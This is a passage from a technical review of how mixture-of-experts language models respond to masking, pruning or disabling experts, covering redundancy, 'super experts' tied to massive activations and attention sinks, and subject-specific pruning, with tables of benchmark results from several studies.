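The fragility of OLMoE's last layer seems to conflict with a result from a larger model. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts and uses eight per token. They prevented the router from choosing the experts with the smallest weights. They then had the model translate programs from one programming language to another and counted how many translations matched or nearly matched the intact model's.

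With 40% of the experts excluded in layers 0 to 9, 64 of 100 translations stayed close, compared with 67 for layers 10 to 29 and 80 for layers 30 to 39. A larger test excluded half the experts in the last five layers (640 in total), and 419 of 500 translations stayed close.

These results come from single runs on one task, and they measure similarity to the intact model's output, not whether the code works. The middle region has twice as many layers as each of the others, so it lost twice as many experts. It suffered about the same damage as the early region, so the early layers were more fragile, layer for layer.

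The two studies removed experts in different ways. Engmann and colleagues removed the experts a token was using, heaviest first, without replacing them. Sharma and colleagues removed the experts with the smallest weights and still gave every token eight experts. Even the most heavily masked layers in their 500-program test left at least 128 to choose from. A model could depend heavily on the experts a token uses in a late layer and still perform well with substitutes. That would reconcile the results, but the models and measures also differ, and only running both procedures on one model would show whether this explanation is right.

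Sharma and colleagues suggest that late layers tolerate the loss of an expert because their experts are interchangeable. The router there spreads its scores almost evenly over the experts. But they also describe the routing in early layers as diffuse, and removing an expert did the most damage there, so diffuse routing can't be the whole explanation. Early errors also pass through more layers, which may account for part of the difference.

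Depth seems to matter differently for language. According to *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), masking the early-layer experts that serve only one language lowered mathematics scores in that language the most. Masking such experts in late layers lowered the scores less, and masking them in middle layers made almost no difference.

### Blocking the experts that a task uses most

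Li, Wang and colleagues also blocked the experts that the router chose most often for a particular kind of question, such as naming a country's capital or the colour of a fruit's flesh. They compared Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert, with OLMoE and Mixtral, which have none. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which a question earns 1 if the model ranks the correct answer first, one half if second, and so on. The table averages their results over all twelve kinds of question.

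| Model | Shared expert | Routed experts in all | None blocked | Top 1 blocked | Top 5 blocked | Top 10 blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | yes | 1,440 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| OLMoE | no | 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | no | 256 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Blocking the most-used expert barely changed the averages. The largest single loss was in OLMoE's knowledge of fruit colours, where the score fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

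The researchers conclude that a shared expert and greater depth protect a model. Their abstract contrasts a 43% drop on geography in Qwen1.5-MoE with a 76% drop in OLMoE, but the 76% figure is a mistake. In their results, OLMoE's score on capitals fell from 1.00 to 0.76, a drop of 24%, so Qwen1.5-MoE, which has the shared expert, lost more on that task.

Over all twelve tasks, OLMoE did lose more performance than Qwen1.5-MoE, but Mixtral, which has no shared expert, lost the least, so a model can also be robust without one. This was despite Mixtral having the largest share of its experts removed, ten out of 256, or nearly 4%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one network from an older dense model, which would have left them similar to each other. They infer this from related research, because Mixtral's developers have not explained how they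 initialised the experts.

The study also does not show how far the damage spreads. The researchers tested each set of blocked experts only on the questions used to select it, but some experts were used for several kinds of question. Expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE was among the five most used for capitals, languages and birthplaces alike.

### Where the redundancy comes from

The most obvious source of redundancy is that each token uses several experts, but these experts are far from interchangeable. When Li, Wang and colleagues restricted Qwen1.5-MoE to its shared expert and the top-ranked routed expert, the correct answer was among the top ten predictions 82% of the time, compared with 85% when it used all four routed experts. With the shared expert and the *second*-ranked routed expert, it was there only 4% of the time. The model could do without the lower-ranked experts but not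 the top-ranked one, at least when the top-ranked expert was removed in every layer.

Other models show a similar imbalance. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that in DeepSeekMoE, the residual stream plus the top-ranked expert's output points in almost the same direction as the stream plus all six experts' outputs. This similarity somewhat overstates the top expert's contribution, because both sums include the residual stream. But perplexity also rose only moderately when the model used one routed expert instead of six.

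*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can run on four experts per token instead of eight with little loss in performance, provided the router weights are still divided by a total taken over more than those four experts. At the worst setting, 10.4% of the model's answers ran on without finishing, and correcting the total reduced this to 1.4%. Here too, some of the apparent harm from losing experts comes from the weighting.

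Shared experts can make the loss of a routed expert matter less, but the model then depends heavily on the shared experts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, trained matched small models with and without two shared experts per layer, then zeroed each expert in turn. Losing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than losing a routed one. They also replaced the router with random choice, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this did much less harm to the model with shared experts, because those experts supplied so much of the output that it hardly mattered which routed experts ran.

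*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) had already reported that a routed expert can't replace a shared one. Disabling the shared expert made the model worse, even when the router chose one more expert to compensate. The paper also reports that disabling the top routed experts hurt DeepSeekMoE more than GShard, an older design, and presents this as a sign of less redundancy among DeepSeekMoE's routed experts. This seems at odds with the result from Li, Ma and colleagues, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing because DeepSeekMoE differs from GShard in the size of its experts as well as in having a shared one.

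Load balancing probably adds redundancy too. The usual penalty on uneven use prevents any single routed expert from taking over the processing that nearly every token needs, so several experts have to learn the same common material. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the model of that name, notes that the penalty makes it difficult for some experts to run more often than others. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) tracked a measure of redundancy through training and found that the standard penalty increases it, mainly because many experts see similar tokens. The researchers did not remove any experts to confirm this.

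Removing some experts has little effect because they contribute almost nothing to the model's output. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 routed experts and one shared expert in each of 31 layers. In the lowest layers, the routed experts' weights shrank to about a tenth of the size of those in healthy layers. The training loss looked normal. The load-balancing figures did too, because the router kept sending tokens to these experts. Masking every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality. Jin and colleagues also found such collapsed layers in released models, including Qwen3.5 and MiMo-v2.5-pro.

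Such an expert does no work, so removing it would look like perfect fault masking even though no other expert has taken over for it. It is also useless as a backup. When the researchers changed the training so that the low layers became useful early on, a 180-billion-parameter version gained 2.8 points on MMLU. That change would presumably also make losing those experts more harmful.

Redundancy also depends on the training data. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same total amount of text but varied how often the text repeated. They zeroed each expert in turn and took the median rise in loss. Without repetition, this rise was larger in models with fewer experts. Repeating the text 32 times multiplied the rise by 1.1 in a model with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in one with 128. Dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network's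 output during training, reduced the rise at every level of repetition. Jha and colleagues suggest that dropout stops the model from depending on any single expert.

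## Can losing a few experts break the whole model?

Losing a few experts can break some models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and Su and colleagues found that disabling three particular ones leaves it unable to solve mathematics problems that it normally gets right. It starts on a problem, then repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. Su and colleagues call these "super experts" and also found them in DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral.

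### How to find a super expert

The researchers wanted to find the source of massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. Earlier work had described these in dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, they might have come from all the active experts together, from a few of them, or from elsewhere in the model. The researchers therefore recorded the size of the largest number in each expert's output over a sample of text.

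They classify an expert as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

- Its largest output exceeds that of 99.5% of the model's experts.
- Its largest output is more than a tenth of the largest that any expert produces.
- It belongs to a layer where massive activations form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts that qualify are number 68 in layer 1, number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3. The three largest outputs in the model are 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth is 63.5, so the exact cutoffs hardly matter. The same three experts stand out in the base model and in the versions with further training, and across English, Chinese, mathematics, code, legal and medical text.

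The third condition matters because some experts in the last layer also produce very large outputs. Disabling three of those in Qwen3 raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, so a large output alone doesn't make an expert critical.

| Model | Experts in all | Super experts | Average score, intact | Without super experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
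| Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning mode off) | 6,144 | 3 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 1 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.51 |

Drawing the random experts from the whole model made just as little difference.

The random control is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Five of R1's ten super experts are shared experts, and a random draw would almost never include one. Losing five shared experts might do great harm whether or not they produce massive activations. One result counts somewhat against this explanation. The large-output experts in R1's last layer also include a shared expert, and disabling that group did not make the model repeat itself. Qwen3 and Mixtral have no shared experts, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

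### Which tasks suffer

With reasoning mode off, Qwen3 lost points on all nine tests. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each loss by the number of points the intact model scored above random guessing.

| Test | Intact | Without super experts | Points lost | Share of margin over guessing lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, written answers) | 89.61 | 42.38 | 47.23 | 53% |
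| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.82 | 56.03 | 21.79 | 41% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 59.63 | 39.31 | 20.32 | 59% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 88.72 | 70.73 | 17.99 | 46% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.56 | 62.12 | 8.44 | 41% |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 79.33 | 72.52 | 6.81 | 23% |
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 52.65 | 46.08 | 6.57 | 24% |
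| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 34.20 | 29.80 | 4.40 | 48% |
| ARC-easy (easier school science) | 79.50 | 76.05 | 3.45 | 6% |

Su and colleagues don't calculate a damage index, but their scores give one of about 0.34, since GSM8K accounts for 47.23 of the 137.0 points lost. Damage spread evenly over nine tests would give 0.11. If each test's loss is measured as a share of its margin over guessing instead of in raw points, the index falls to 0.17 and HellaSwag becomes the worst-hit test. So the damage is uneven but widespread, and much of the apparent concentration on mathematics comes from GSM8K having the most points to lose.

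GSM8K is also the only one of the nine tests that requires the model to write out an answer. The results with reasoning mode on suggest that having to write out an answer matters more than the subject. In that mode the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as DeepSeek-R1 always does.

| Test | Qwen3, intact | Qwen3, 3 experts disabled | DeepSeek-R1, intact | DeepSeek-R1, 10 experts disabled |
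| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science, four options) | 61.62 | 18.69 | 71.50 | 5.05 |
| MATH-500 | 88.00 | 1.40 | 97.60 | 4.00 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.00 | 0.00 | 79.33 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.33 | 0.00 | 66.33 | 0.00 |
| Programming (HumanEval for Qwen3, LiveCodeBench for R1) | 43.90 | 0.00 | 63.44 | 0.00 |
| Average | 69.37 | 4.02 | 75.64 | 1.81 |
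| Perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

Programming scores collapsed as completely as mathematics scores. On the science questions, both damaged models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often never reached an answer. The results fit a simpler explanation than the harm to mathematical reasoning that Su and colleagues emphasise, which is that the damaged models fail at any task that requires them to write at length.

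### Why perplexity misses the collapse

Disabling ten experts cost DeepSeek-R1 nearly all its ability on these tests, while its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. That is an increase in loss of 0.44 nats per token, or a fall in the typical probability of the correct next token from 30% to 19%. The damaged R1 still has a lower perplexity than the intact Qwen3. (The comparison is rough, because the two models divide text into tokens differently.)

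Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else has written. Whatever the model predicts, the test software supplies the true token before the model predicts the next one. Developers train models the same way, using a method called teacher forcing. A bad prediction therefore raises the loss at one token without affecting later predictions. When the model writes its own answer, it has to continue from text that includes its mistakes.

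Suppose a fault gives each token a 0.1% chance of introducing an error from which the answer can't recover. Perplexity might hardly change, but a 5,000-token answer would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding such an error. Su and colleagues show one of R1's failed answers, which begins by discussing the domain of a function and ends by repeating "the".

Perplexity can also fail to reflect damage that shows up on multiple-choice tests, where the model writes nothing. *What We Keep of What We Forget* reports that removing expert 54 in layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the single loss that lowered test scores by 5.17 points, raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76. Mistakes building up over a long answer can't explain this gap, because the tests didn't require written answers.

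Multiple-choice scores can also miss severe damage. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, zeroed single weights inside Qwen3's three super experts. The model then wrote gibberish in conversation but still scored above chance on MMLU. According to Wesel, the correct letter can remain the most probable of the four options even when all four have become unlikely. Pruning produces a similar gap. *What We Keep of What We Forget* reports that three models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy after a quarter of their experts were replaced with constants, but at most 65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their programming scores.

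### How one expert affects every token

The damage starts at the first token of the text, which can attend only to itself because no tokens come before it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show that attention in dense models therefore applies the same linear operation to the first token of every text. This pushes the token's vector towards the same direction whatever the word is. In seven dense models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

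In Qwen3, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token but spreads its scores more evenly for other tokens. The super experts produce extreme outputs for the first token. According to Su and colleagues, the weights responsible in all three experts write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, number 940 of 2,048, so the peak builds up over layers 1, 2 and 3. The peak disappeared when the researchers disabled all three experts.

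Later layers add to the stream but don't replace it, so the peak persists. In the dense models that Sun and colleagues studied, the intermediate layers' contributions to those coordinates were a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the peak. A few late layers then removed the peak by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

Before the attention layer processes a vector, the model normalises it, or rescales it to a standard length. Take a toy stream with four coordinates and two different first tokens, (1, −2, 0.5, 800) and (−3, 1, 2, 800). Rescaling both to length 2 gives roughly (0.003, −0.005, 0.001, 2) and (−0.008, 0.003, 0.005, 2). The two vectors are now almost identical, because the fourth coordinate is so large that rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero. Sun and colleagues describe the result as a near-constant vector that works like extra parameters, since it is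 almost the same in every text.

Many attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer, use this constant vector as a default target. Each head divides its attention over the available tokens in shares that must add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. When a head has nothing useful to add, it can leave the stream almost unchanged by putting most of its attention on the first token, which contributes little because the vector that attention copies from it is short. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention in this way an attention sink.

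Su and colleagues measured the effect on the sinks with a sink decay rate. For each head, they divide the first token's share of attention after the removal by its share before. They average this ratio over the heads and subtract the average from one. If every head's attention to the first token fell from 60% to 6%, the rate would be 90%. In Qwen3 it was about 90% or higher across the layers. Attention that had gone to a nearly empty token now went to words, so heads that should have added almost nothing mixed unneeded material into the stream at every position.

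Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tested part of this chain more precisely in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They removed only the coordinate of expert 68's output that carries the peak, and only at the first three positions of the text. From layer 3 on, the sink lost about two thirds of its share of attention. A random change of the same size moved much less attention, so the peak itself helps create the sink.

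The evidence is weaker for the last step, that losing the sink causes the bad output. Removing the experts destroys both the peak and the sink, and the output may suffer because the model also uses the peak for something else. A stronger test would keep the experts disabled, restore the sink another way, and check whether the model recovers.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about why the damaged model fails to stop. Su and colleagues suggest that it can no longer recognise where a text should end. Their evidence comes from a dense Llama model, in which the features most closely tied to the corresponding weights respond to the end-of-text marker. Wesel found nearly the reverse in Qwen3. With three weights zeroed, the model often ended its reply immediately at ordinary settings, and the gibberish appeared when Wesel made token selection much more random. A missing stop signal therefore does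 not fully describe what the super experts do.

### A shared service inside one expert

Suppose the company with separate payroll, email and invoicing services keeps its only login server on the payroll machine. If that machine fails, nobody can use email or invoicing either. The company's diagram shows three separate services but not the login server they share.

A super expert is in a similar position. It has the same size and kind of weights as the other experts in its layer, and the router selects it in the same way. But it supplies the reference point that attention uses throughout the model. A token in the middle of a page depends on expert 68 even if the router never sends that token there. A fault in this expert never stays dormant for long, because every text has a first token.

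This also explains why super experts don't stand out in usage statistics. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that Qwen3's router sends each one 0.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens as the average expert gets. A super expert needs to process only one token near the start, and thousands of later tokens can then rely on the result.

Pruning by frequency of use can therefore remove a critical expert while keeping ones that matter far less. *What We Keep of What We Forget* compared several criteria for choosing which half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts to remove. The model scored about six points lower when the least-used experts were removed than when the method from MoNE chose them, and no other criterion removed expert 54 in layer 3. Keeping that expert recovered 5.46 points (91% of the gap) with one sample of text and 5.28 points (83%) with another.

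Aleksandrov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3. They adapted the model to label online comments by adding trained vectors to its input or its attention layers, then removed the least-used half of the experts in each layer, thousands in total. Two of the adapted versions stopped giving any readable answers. When the researchers removed the same number of experts but spared the three super experts, those two versions scored 0.803 and 0.768, close to the 0.816 and 0.805 they scored with all their experts.

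The three super experts may partly compensate for each other's loss. Removing the least-used half of the experts from the unadapted Qwen3 also removed the super experts in layers 1 and 2, but the model still gave readable answers. The one in layer 3 may have produced a large enough peak alone. But one of the adapted versions that collapsed had also lost only those two super experts, so having the third does not reliably prevent collapse.

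Sending tokens to a backup expert doesn't solve the problem. *What We Keep of What We Forget* excluded both of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts at the router, and the model still lost 8.86 points with other experts in their places. It lost less, 5.96 points, when the researchers removed half of all its experts by MoNE's criterion and let the router choose among the rest. Perplexity rose by 20% with substitutes, and by 70% when Su and colleagues skipped the same experts without replacing them. The substitutes may have helped a little, though the two studies measured perplexity under different conditions.

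### Which models have super experts?

Later studies confirm Su and colleagues' finding in the same models. In October 2026, Aleksandrov and colleagues found the same three experts in Qwen3. With those experts disabled, the unadapted model's score on labelling comments fell to 0.328, the same score as a model that never gives a label. Wesel had already found the three experts by searching for critical individual weights. *What We Keep of What We Forget* found both of the experts previously published for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

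But not every mixture-of-experts model has super experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* found none in OLMoE or in Moonlight, which has the same expert layout as DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Values in OLMoE's residual stream are about a hundred times smaller than in DeepSeek's, so the researchers adjusted the test. It then flagged only the expert in layer 1 whose removal did no harm. In Moonlight, activations grow from layer to layer without a sudden jump.

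Nobody has established why some models develop super experts. Wesel found that three other mixture-of-experts models also had activation spikes but stayed coherent when he zeroed the weights that produced them. He suggests that Qwen3's experts can specialise more because its load balancing evens out their use over a large batch of text rather than within each small part of it. He suggests that Moonlight's super experts may result from its unusual training algorithm. He tested neither idea because that would require expensive training runs.

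Some cases are intermediate. *Less is MoE* (2026) masked twelve internal dimensions that had extreme values in Qwen1.5-MoE, which substantially weakened the attention sink in the middle layers. The study didn't compare them with other dimensions with equally large values, so it doesn't show that those twelve are the sink's only source.

### Do newer designs remove the weakness?

If super experts matter because they give attention somewhere to go, providing another place for it should make them less critical. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each attention head has a learned sink, which absorbs attention without pointing to any token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash uses a similar method, and that the developers of LongCat-Flash added penalties during training to suppress sinks and massive activations directly.

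Aleksandrov and colleagues found two experts in gpt-oss-20b that meet the criterion for super experts: expert 5 in layer 6 and expert 5 in layer 17. Their outputs reach 43,008 and 54,272, far above anything in Qwen3. Yet with both disabled, the unadapted model's score on labelling comments rose from 0.631 to 0.660. The largest drop among the adapted versions was from 0.784 to 0.726.

The attention measurements suggest why. In the layers that can attend to the whole text, the first token's share of attention fell from 12.5% to 1.1%. The learned sink took up 5.0 of those 11.4 points, and other tokens took up the rest. This is about the closest available evidence to a test of restoring a sink while the experts are missing. It supports the idea that the lost sink causes much of the damage in Qwen3, but the two models differ in many other ways. The result also covers only one task with short answers,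 and Aleksandrov and colleagues say only that this task and this text don't need the peak. Qwen3 kept nearly half of its GSM8K score without its super experts but failed almost completely on longer problems, so gpt-oss-20b should be tested on those problems before anyone concludes that it can safely lose its experts.

Gating goes further than a learned sink by removing the need for a sink. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token, so it can switch the head off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gating eliminated sinks in dense models and in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the best version reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about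 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared a single gate value, activations fell but the first token kept 30.1% of the attention.

That last result shows that massive activations and sinks don't always occur together. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations cause sinks, because in the models it examines, sinks consistently appear in the layers after the activations begin. This describes ordinary trained models, but a model can learn to form sinks in another way. Sun and colleagues trained dense models with seven billion parameters and added a second normalisation step at the end of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of how common sinks are barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Gating removed both the sinks and the massive activations with little increase in perplexity.

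So a language model needs neither massive activations nor sinks to predict text well, and developers can avoid both. Avoiding them may also remove the dependence on a few experts, but that is still a prediction. The gating and normalisation experiments measured activations, attention and the quality of the intact model, but they did not disable experts and test what remained. Repeating the procedure of Su and colleagues on a gated model would not fully settle the question, because it looks for extreme outputs and would miss an expert that the whole model relied on for some other reason. Finding such an expert would require disabling the experts one by one and having the model write long answers each time.

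## When many experts are pruned, does the damage follow subject lines?

Pruning often damages one subject more than others, but the damage rarely stays within that subject. How far it spreads depends on which experts researchers remove and on the text they use to choose those experts.

### Do experts specialise by subject?

Damage can follow subject lines only if different subjects depend on different experts, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee", a group of routed experts that the router consistently picks for mathematics, law and biology alike. If that is right, removing a committee member should harm performance in every subject.

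*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) accepts that experts specialise. If the router didn't send them different inputs, they would become duplicates and waste the model's parameters. But the paper argues that routing reflects the geometry of the tokens' vectors, and that nobody should expect this geometry to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

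By contrast, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats individual experts as useful units for interpreting a model. The strongest evidence that subjects have their own experts comes from pruning. Dong, Peng and colleagues (*Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, 2025) ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts by the total router weight they received on mathematics, science and programming problems. The top 16 of the 256 experts in a layer were largely different for each subject. The top 128 overlapped more, though many still appeared on only one subject's list.

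Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models tested. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, ran pruning experiments on Mixtral 8x7B and found that the choice of sample text has little effect on how often the router uses each expert. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and Dong and colleagues suggest that models with many small experts have more room to specialise. *MoE Lens* takes a middle position, finding some specialisation by domain but also that the models rely mainly on a small set of experts.

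Zhou and colleagues explain how both sides could be right. For each of nine kinds of text, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected for random sets. So each kind of text has mostly its own neurons, plus a common group larger than chance would produce.

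As described earlier, those neurons are in experts that mostly serve other subjects too. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 16% of experts with more than their share of one subject's neurons receive 40% of the router's assignments for that subject and 14% of its assignments for other subjects. The remaining 60% of the subject's assignments go to other experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE the difference is small, at 27% against 23%.

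This division appears early in training. After OLMoE had trained on 20 billion tokens, samples of the same kind already shared 71% of their top neurons, compared with 21% for samples of different kinds. The gap stayed about the same through the rest of training, although the neurons changed a great deal.

### Removing the experts that only one subject uses

Dong and colleagues then removed some of R1's subject-specific experts. For each of the three subjects, they listed the half of each layer's experts that received the most router weight, and removed the experts found only on that subject's list. They scored each damaged model on all three subjects.

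| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.08 | 63.32 | 70.91 |
| Mathematics only | 67.33 | 65.27 | 69.19 |
| Programming only | 78.67 | 55.68 | 71.72 |
| Science only | 79.33 | 61.07 | 59.09 |

Each removal lowered the score on the matching test by 7.6 to 11.8 points and changed the other scores by at most 2.25 points in either direction. The paper reports the programming loss as 6.64, but the scores it lists differ by 7.64. The damage index is 0.85 for mathematics, 1.00 for programming and 0.84 for science. Evenly spread damage would give 0.33.

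This is a double dissociation, so a difference in fragility can't explain it. Answer format can't explain it either, because R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning on all three tests. The researchers also predicted from routing which test would suffer, so the result meets most of the conditions for fault containment.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the loss in mathematics amounts to about three of them. The experiment also had no control that removed the same number of experts at random.

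The design spared every expert that ranked highly for two or three subjects, and those are the experts whose loss is most likely to cause widespread damage. R1 kept 83% to 88% of its score in each subject after losing the experts that ranked highly for that subject alone. Most of its ability in mathematics therefore survives without the mathematics-only experts, and much of it probably depends on experts that the subjects share.

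### Removing the neurons that one subject uses most

In the experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues zeroed 10% of neurons for one kind of text at a time, including any that were also important for other kinds. Mathematics scores collapsed as completely as programming scores did. With the code set zeroed, all six models scored at most 0.40% on MBPP, another test of short programs. With either of two mathematics sets zeroed, they scored at most 1.06% on GSM8K and 7.60% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems.

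These losses are far larger than those in R1, but nobody knows whether they were contained, because the researchers scored each damaged model only on matching tests.

The losses also depended on the form of the task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 83.58% on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese. Zeroing the neurons most important for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score to 39.97%. Zeroing the same number of neurons, chosen for their importance to written Chinese answers, lowered it only to 76.37%, about a sixth of the first drop.

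Medicine gave the weakest results. Scores on PubMedQA fell by 4.8 to 38 points in five models. In the sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE, the score rose only because the damage changed which answers the model tended to give, so a table of scores alone would wrongly show an improvement.

The cross-lingual study of single facts, described earlier, did check whether the damage spread to other facts. Disabling the experts for one fact harmed recall of other facts barely more than disabling random experts did, so the damage seems narrow, at least among factual questions. The test doesn't cover unrelated abilities such as programming.

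### How developers choose which experts to keep

Developers who prune a model to save memory usually remove a quarter to three quarters of its experts. They run the model on a small body of sample text, called calibration data, score the experts by their activity, and delete the lowest-scoring ones. This method is likely to delete experts that are rarely active on the sample text, even if they are important for other kinds of text.

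EASY-EP, the method of Dong and colleagues, scores expert i as

score(i) = Σ gᵢ(t) · ‖Eᵢ(t)‖ · (1 − cos(hₜ, h′ₜ))

where the sum runs over the tokens t in the sample. The first two factors are the expert's router weight and the length of its output. The last compares the direction of the token's residual stream before and after the layer adds the routed experts' output. If the experts hardly turn the vector, the cosine is close to 1 and the token counts for almost nothing. REAP, the pruning method described earlier, leaves out this third factor.

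Identifying the experts for a subject takes very little sample text. Dong and colleagues found that five programming problems identified more than 90% of the experts that larger samples did. When experts were ranked using four sets of mathematics problems, the top halves overlapped by more than 84%, while two random halves would overlap by 50%.

Pruning that scores experts one at a time can keep duplicates. Suppose experts A and B produce almost the same large output, while C produces a smaller output that no other expert can. Ranking by output size keeps A and B, but A and C would reproduce the layer better. OptEP, the method in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026), therefore chooses experts jointly. It gives each expert a number between 0 and 1 that scales its router score, adjusts these numbers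 until the layer's output is close to the original, and keeps the experts with the largest numbers.

Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 97.60% on MATH-500 with all 128 experts in each layer, and 91.87% with only 32, chosen using mathematics problems. Programming seems to need more experts. With 48 experts per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 97% of its MATH-500 score but only 81% of its LiveCodeBench score. Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer, lost a larger share of its score when two were removed from each layer. Its GSM8K score fell from 47.61% to 25.32% when OptEP chose the experts to remove, and to 20.15% when they were chosen at random.

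OptEP's results show how many experts are enough for a subject, but not how pruning the rest affects performance on other subjects. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated a model on mathematics or code, they tested it only on that same subject.

### What happens to the other subjects

Dong and colleagues did test pruned models on other subjects. For each pruned model, they kept the half of R1's routed experts that EASY-EP selected using one subject, then ran six tests. The table also shows results for a half chosen by averaging the experts' scores across all the subjects, and for a random half.

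| Half of the experts chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Operating a computer | Medical licensing exam | Finance exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (all experts kept) | 77.08 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 40.51 | 92.66 | 82.10 |
| Mathematics | 79.17 | 46.11 | 46.91 | 3.47 | 46.43 | 58.20 |
| Programming | 38.00 | 61.11 | 39.90 | 15.97 | 41.79 | 53.00 |
| Science | 64.64 | 53.59 | 70.12 | 4.17 | 75.88 | 57.50 |
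| All subjects | 75.94 | 57.63 | 70.36 | 34.17 | 91.20 | 57.95 |
| Random | 8.33 | 20.96 | 34.95 | 7.64 | 57.66 | 0.00 |

The pruned models scored almost as well as before on the subject used for calibration but lost points on every other subject, though fewer on related ones. Of the three single-subject models, the one pruned for science did best on the medical exam, and the one pruned for programming did best at operating a computer.

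The medical scores are the clearest sign that subjects matter. A random half of the experts scored 57.66, while the halves chosen for mathematics and programming scored 46.43 and 41.79. Choosing experts for mathematics apparently removes more medical ability than choosing them at random. The random half was also at a disadvantage, because a random draw would keep all five of R1's routed super experts only about once in 32 tries.

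Still, a model that kept only half its experts, chosen using calibration data from all the subjects, nearly matched the full model on everything except finance and, to a lesser extent, programming and operating a computer. This would be impossible if each subject relied on its own separate half, so the subjects must share many experts, as the standing-committee account predicts. Half the experts are enough for both mathematics and medicine, so the model pruned for mathematics failed at medicine mainly because its calibration data included no medicine.

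The kind of text matters as well as its subject. EASY-EP normally selects experts using problems together with R1's own worked answers. When Dong and colleagues instead used the kind of text models are trained on, on the same subject, the AIME score fell from 79.17 to 29.33 and the LiveCodeBench score from 61.11 to 38.32, although GPQA fell only from 70.12 to 66.16. With general web text, R1 scored zero on AIME and LiveCodeBench and 28.92 on GPQA, where guessing gives 25. This suggests that experts are not divided by subject alone, since any mathematical text should then have identified the ones that mathematics needs.

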